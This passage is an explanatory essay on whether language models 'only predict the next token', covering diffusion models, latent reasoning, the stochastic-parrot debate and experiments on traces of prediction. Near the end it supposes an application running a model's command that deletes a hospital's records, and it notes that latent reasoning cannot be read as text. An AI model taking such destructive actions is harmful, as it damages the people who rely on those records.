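*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives a higher average speed of about 1,500 tokens per second across all its tests. The advantage is largest for a single user, because an ordinary model serving one user leaves most of a chip's computing power idle while the chip reads the weights from memory. A busy server already uses that spare power by processing many users' requests together.

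DiffusionGemma was converted from Gemma 4 with extra training that used less than a tenth of the original number of tokens, so its lower scores do not show how good a diffusion model can be. In October 2026 Inception released Mercury 3, a commercial diffusion model that generates 1,068 tokens per second. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two fast ordinary models, on a range of benchmarks while running four to eight times faster. Other current diffusion models include NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, with up to 35 billion parameters, and LLaDA, with up to 100 billion.

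According to Kuleshov and colleagues, nobody has yet trained a diffusion model on the scale of the largest left-to-right systems. One obstacle has been the computation required, which an earlier estimate put at 16 times what left-to-right models need to predict text equally well. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) trained about 1,700 models with newer designs and found that pretraining diffusion models takes far less computation than the earlier estimate suggested.

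### Reasoning without writing

In a chain of thought, only the chosen token carries a result forward, so the network has to recompute whatever else the final vector represented, such as a second plausible step. Latent reasoning removes this bottleneck by feeding the vector back directly. If $h_t$ is the final vector at one position, the input at the next position is

$$e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where *g* either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After *K* such steps, the model goes back to choosing tokens and writes its answer:

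$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_m P(y_m \mid x, e_1, \dots, e_K, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two methods of this kind. Coconut starts with written reasoning and replaces it with vectors stage by stage during training. CODI trains a model to compress its written reasoning into vectors.

The latent steps use no sampler, so the prompt and the weights alone determine the vectors. The whole procedure still maps a text to a next-token distribution, with more computation before each answer. Only the latent reasoning has no next-token distribution of its own, and nobody can read it as text.

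The results so far are mixed. In the original 2024 experiments by Shibo Hao and colleagues, a GPT-2 model using Coconut solved about 34 per cent of grade-school mathematics problems. The same model solved 43 per cent with written reasoning, which took about three times as many steps, and 16.5 per cent without any reasoning. On a logic task that required searching among several paths, Coconut scored 97 per cent and written reasoning 77.5 per cent.

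The gains may arise because a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, which would let the model explore them in parallel. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) presents this as a hypothesis. The gains could also come from how the special training changes the weights, and *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues that they do in a model that plays chess.

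Two related designs also add computation without adding readable text. Looped models run the same layers several times before producing an output, and can be trained with the usual next-token loss. Filler tokens give the network extra positions for computation before it answers. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) points out that these positions widen the computation but don't lengthen it, because no result returns to the first layer. Coconut and CODI are research methods, whereas Claude's hidden reasoning consists of tokens that users can't see.

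### Which versions of the claim need left-to-right generation

In a weak sense, even a diffusion model has next-token distributions. By the chain rule, its probabilities of producing whole texts imply a distribution for the token after any opening, though the model never computes that distribution. Any process that writes text, including a person, has next-token distributions in this sense, so we can't learn from this version of the claim how a system works.

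More specific versions do describe how ordinary left-to-right base models work, and each fails for at least one of the newer designs.

| Version of the claim | Multi-token prediction | Diffusion in blocks | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pass predicts only the next token | No, if it keeps the extra modules | No | Only while it writes the answer |
| Pretraining scores only the next token | No | No | Yes, in looped models |
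| A token in the text never changes | Yes | Only in finished blocks | Yes |
| The last layer's result returns to the first layer only as a token | Yes, in the main model | No, in DiffusionGemma | No |

Whether a model works as a next-token predictor can depend on the program that runs it. The same DiffusionGemma weights can generate text by diffusion or one token at a time, and their one-token-at-a-time results are only slightly worse than before the model was converted to diffusion.

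## Is "it only predicts the next token" a fair description?

Both sides of this dispute accept that an ordinary language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. They disagree about whether the word "only" is fair and about the conclusions people draw from it, such as that a model can't understand anything or poses no danger.

### Guessing instead of thinking

In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic that language models write by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", not by thinking. The blogger jsr6720 quotes the essay in *ai and the man behind the curtain* and concedes that this kind of description oversimplifies, but says it captures the main point. Kelsey Piper, who criticises the essay in The Argument, reports that Harper uses it to rebut claims that AI will soon transform employment.

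Harper's description fits a base model's output, but a good guess can take thought. Claude Shannon's volunteers sometimes had to think to make informed guesses about what came next in a hidden passage.

One reader defended Harper in a reply to Piper's article, arguing that fine-tuning and hidden instructions only shift a model's predictions. The reader said that almost all of the model's information is already in the base model, and that companies then work hard to make the output sound like a character talking to the user.

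The claim that training "only shifts the predictions" rules out very little, because every change in what a model writes is a shift in its predictions. That includes training that raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a billion to one half. Some measurements do support the claim, since reinforcement learning can leave the starting model's most likely token unchanged at most positions.

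### Parrots and predictors

The charge that language models are "stochastic parrots" is about meaning, though people often treat it as the same claim as "it only predicts the next token". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that a model trained on text gets only the forms. The paper concludes that the model combines forms according to probability, "without any reference to meaning", and that its text seems coherent because readers automatically imagine an author with beliefs and intentions.

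This argument applies to models trained only on text, whether or not they predict the next token. BERT, one of the paper's main examples, learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. The argument would also apply to a diffusion model trained only on text. A model that predicted the next token in a mixture of text and video, however, would have access to more than linguistic form.

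In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that chatbots only manipulate linguistic form, and suggests that what testers interpret as reasoning may just be a system repeatedly outputting likely next words.

Philosophers disagree about whether a system can learn meaning from form alone. In a 2020 thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller, a very intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to predict their replies. Bender and Koller say the octopus could never grasp what the words mean, because it has never encountered the things they refer to. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) reply that people also know a great deal about things they have never encountered, because one piece of knowledge can serve as evidence for another. Centuries of writing contain knowledge about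 the world, so a system might acquire some of it from text. Gomes and Shyam add that answering this objection does not by itself show that current models have any particular ability.

The parrot argument of Bender, Gebru and colleagues also includes a claim that is easier to test, that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the world. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* cites several experiments that count against this. In one, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and could then read the state of the board from its internal vectors. In another, researchers recovered the latitude and longitude of cities from Llama 2 models, which had never seen a map. In a third, researchers could change a chess-trained network's internal estimate of the players' skill.

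These results are hard to reconcile with a model that tracks only which words occur together. But as Gilestro accepts, a representation can help a model predict text without the model understanding what the text means.

### When to speak of belief

Murray Shanahan's 2024 paper *Talking About Large Language Models* is often cited for the view that models are just next-token predictors. Grzankowski and colleagues quote its statement that many tasks that demand intelligence in humans "can be reduced to next-token prediction". But the paper is hardly dismissive, since it also calls it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems a model has not seen before.

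In a later note, Shanahan denies taking a reductionist position and says that "cast as" would have been better than "reduced to". The paper was about when words such as "belief" are appropriate. Shanahan thinks these words apply most naturally to creatures that act, find things out and change what they do as a result.

Shanahan therefore arranges systems on a ladder:

1. The bare model, a function that does nothing until a larger system runs it.
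2. A simple chatbot, which samples tokens and takes turns with a user.
3. A system that also accepts images.
4. A system that can take actions such as fetching web pages or running code.
5. A system that controls a robot, or an avatar in a simulated world.

The word "belief" needs fewer caveats with each step up. Calling a simple chatbot's statements beliefs is still misleading, because the chatbot can't, for example, check whether a particular pot is full of water.

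Every step on this ladder can use the same kind of next-token predictor, so prediction itself can't be what makes the word "belief" inappropriate. The lower steps lack a way to check statements against the world, which current assistants have to some extent. When a video game that Piper was modifying crashed, Claude found the latest screenshot on the computer, read the error message and fixed the code. Reading the screenshot is fairly close to what a person does when they check a statement by going to look.

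### From wallpaper cleaner to toy

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that later training gives a model a new function. They start with the even more reductive description that a language model only crunches numbers. Hardly anyone settles for that description, because developers adjusted the numbers so that the model would predict tokens. By the same reasoning, the description should change again when developers adjust the model further to answer questions and give advice.

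A new use alone does not change what a product is. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and adapted it for play, for example by adding colors. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the basic product has stayed largely the same, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer. A chatbot is like Play-Doh because its developers retrained it for its new use.

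This is a good reason to call a chatbot a question-answerer and to judge it by its answers. But a thing's function depends on its history, which is a poor guide to its abilities. By this standard, a base model with a few sample exchanges in its prompt is still a predictor that someone happens to use as a chatbot. Yet the base version of Llama 2 70B, prompted this way, scored slightly higher than the official chat version. People who think that models understand nothing can still accept that a chatbot's function is to answer questions, just as a thermostat controls temperature without understanding it.

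Second, Grzankowski and colleagues argue that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" leaves out useful explanations. They compare this description to the gene's-eye view in biology, which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. Some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves, even when this damages the genome as a whole. Biologists must also consider selection on the whole genome to explain what happens to these genes. Similarly, next-token prediction explains how a model assembles a sentence but leaves out the learned structure that makes the sentence a sensible answer.

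Research on line breaks provides a direct example of this in a language model, so the claim doesn't depend on an analogy with biology, which couldn't prove it. Inserting "@@" disturbs Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks. The attention heads that count characters explain why, but next-token prediction alone doesn't.

### What shaped a system and how it works

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that people confuse the process that shaped a system with the way the system works. Besides the comparison with evolution, he uses predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. On this theory, a child learns addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child is still doing addition. If people are predictors in this sense and can do arithmetic, then being a predictor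 does not prevent a model from doing arithmetic.

The argument doesn't depend on predictive coding being right. Gilestro makes a similar point about brain cells, which only pass on electrical and chemical signals. Nobody concludes from this that people can't reason, so describing a system's simplest operations doesn't show what the whole system can't do.

These comparisons show that one inference fails, but not that any particular model reasons. Alexander also suggests that the inside of a model probably looks like a world-model, as a brain's does, but that is a separate claim that needs evidence from actual networks.

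*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) also takes a deflationary view, but without relying on the word "only". It argues that "reasoning" in language models is not meaningfully different from inference under uncertainty, and recommends measuring how well models handle uncertainty instead of debating whether they reason.

### Trained for approval

Piper's main objection is that later training replaces the goal of prediction with the goal of producing responses that developers approve of. Piper therefore suggests describing chatbots as machines that interpret text and identify the response that will get the most approval.

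Alexander's point about what shaped a system also applies to this new description, because a network can be trained for approval without containing anything that estimates approval. The earlier training also still matters, because the usual KL penalty keeps the new distribution close to the starting model's.

Piper also says that almost all of the intelligent behaviour people see in AI comes from this later work. The reader claims nearly the opposite, that almost all the information is in the base model. Results from small open models favor the reader's claim. In mathematics, a base model recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning by using only a few tokens from its trained version.

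Another of Piper's arguments is weaker. Piper asks how chatbots can write grammatical but deliberately surprising text if they only produce the most likely token. But surprising text is a likely continuation when the prompt asks for it.

### Traces of prediction

Evolutionary comparisons can also support the prediction view. Mammals' bodies evolved for walking on four legs, which helps explain why people, who walk on two, are prone to back pain. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue that a system's original task can leave traces when it takes on a new one. They predicted that language models would be more accurate when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter.

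One of their tasks used a cipher called rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Decoding works the same way whatever the message says. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news service and replaced some words with unlikely ones to make a less probable set. They then shuffled the words of that set to make a third, very improbable set. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent.

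| Task | What varied | High probability | Low probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | The answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97 | 53 |
| Encoding into rot-13 | The input | 21 | 11 |

GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. It got 42 per cent right in ordinary Pig Latin, a word game that moves the first consonants of a word to the end, and 23 per cent in a rare variant. Its mistakes could be fluent, as when it decoded a sentence in a cipher that shifts each letter 12 places through the alphabet. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

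McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the answer is as text. With perfect knowledge of the cipher, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second wouldn't matter. If that knowledge is imperfect, a wrong answer can have a higher product than the right one because it is more probable as text.

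Suppose there are only two candidate answers, and the model's knowledge of the cipher favors the right one by 20 to 1. If both are equally probable as text, the right answer gets 95 per cent of the probability. If the wrong one is 100 times as probable as text, the right answer gets only 17 per cent. In that second case, a model whose knowledge of the cipher favored the right answer by 1,000 to 1 would give it 91 per cent. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a network computes the two factors separately, and they say only that improbable answers are harder for a model, not that they are impossible.

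Training a model to reason reduces the effect but does not necessarily remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

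The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, o1 was 100 per cent accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent accurate with the second letters, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. The difference returned on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

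These experiments are the best evidence that next-token training still explains something about finished systems, but they do not show that the systems only predict the next token. A person reading bad handwriting may also mistake an unusual word for a common one, because anyone who relies on what is common to resolve doubt will have this bias. A diffusion model trained on the same text would probably have it too.

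The results count against some of Piper's advice. Piper says the best way to predict Claude's behaviour on almost all computer tasks is to ask what a very smart and motivated person would do. But GPT-4's accuracy at decoding rot-13 messages varied almost fourfold depending on the words in the message, while a person who can decode one such message can decode any other.

### Newer tests

The version of o1 in that study dates from September 2024, and models have improved greatly since. Some 2026 models still fail at surprisingly simple tasks, but probability is not the only possible reason.

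*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro could exactly copy strings made from two symbols, such as 0 and 1. All three failed on a substantial share of the strings, and their accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50 per cent. In one test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. The more blocks they left intact, the worse the models copied the string.

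Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the way transformers represent position. They suggest that a model finds its place by matching what it has just written to an earlier passage, and a repetitive string contains many matches. They changed the design to give each token a row and a column, as in a grid. Small networks with this design, trained on the copying task, could perfectly copy strings up to 1,000 times longer than those they had trained on. These networks also predict the next token, so the failure can't come from prediction alone.

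If accuracy simply rose with the probability of the answer, the most repetitive strings should have been the easiest, since they are highly predictable. But a bias towards probable text would tend to smooth out an occasional flipped symbol in a regular pattern, because the flip is very improbable. Both causes may therefore contribute.

Models have become better at counting, but their accuracy still depends on how the list is formatted. According to *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Fable 5 counts lists of up to 317 items with only a few isolated errors, then begins to fail within a narrow range of lengths. One frontier model counted up to 89 items separated by commas but only up to 19 separated by section signs (§). This fits McCoy and colleagues' account, because commas are much more common separators, but differences in how the text splits into tokens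 could also explain it.

Using tools can avoid much of the problem. McCoy and colleagues suggested adding components that don't rely on probability, such as programs that run code. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models doing tasks such as arithmetic and tracking permutations were right 17 to 45 per cent of the time when they worked through them in writing, and 77 to 95 per cent of the time when they used tools. A model calls a tool by writing tokens, so a system can overcome some weaknesses of next-token prediction while still using it.

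### No understanding, no planning, no danger

Whether a model understands depends on what understanding requires. If it requires direct experience of the things words refer to, a model trained only on text lacks it, however it generates text. If it requires using internal representations to answer new questions, the experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude suggests that some models have at least part of it.

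Gilestro asks sceptics to say in advance what test would change their minds, and to accept the same test for people and animals. Doubts about whether a model's words connect to the world, or whether a benchmark measures what it should, can meet this standard. Harper's claim that language models will never understand anything seems to fail it, unless Harper can say what evidence would count against the claim.

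Predicting the next token does not rule out planning either, since Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some of its rhymes. Jacopin leaves open how large a model must be to plan rhymes in the same way.

The conclusion about danger is the weakest, because the harm a system can do depends on what happens to its output. Grzankowski and colleagues say it would be hard to see how AI systems could pose an existential threat if they were just next-token predictors. But if an application runs whatever commands a model writes, a command that deletes a hospital's records does the same damage whether or not the model understood it. Likewise, a company can replace a worker with software that does the job without understanding it.

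Bender, Gebru and colleagues use the parrot argument to warn that readers may trust fluent text even though no one meant it or is accountable for it, and that such text can spread the biases in the training data. They reproduce a passage in which GPT-3, prompted by researchers studying extremism, answered questions about a Russian mercenary group in fluent detail.
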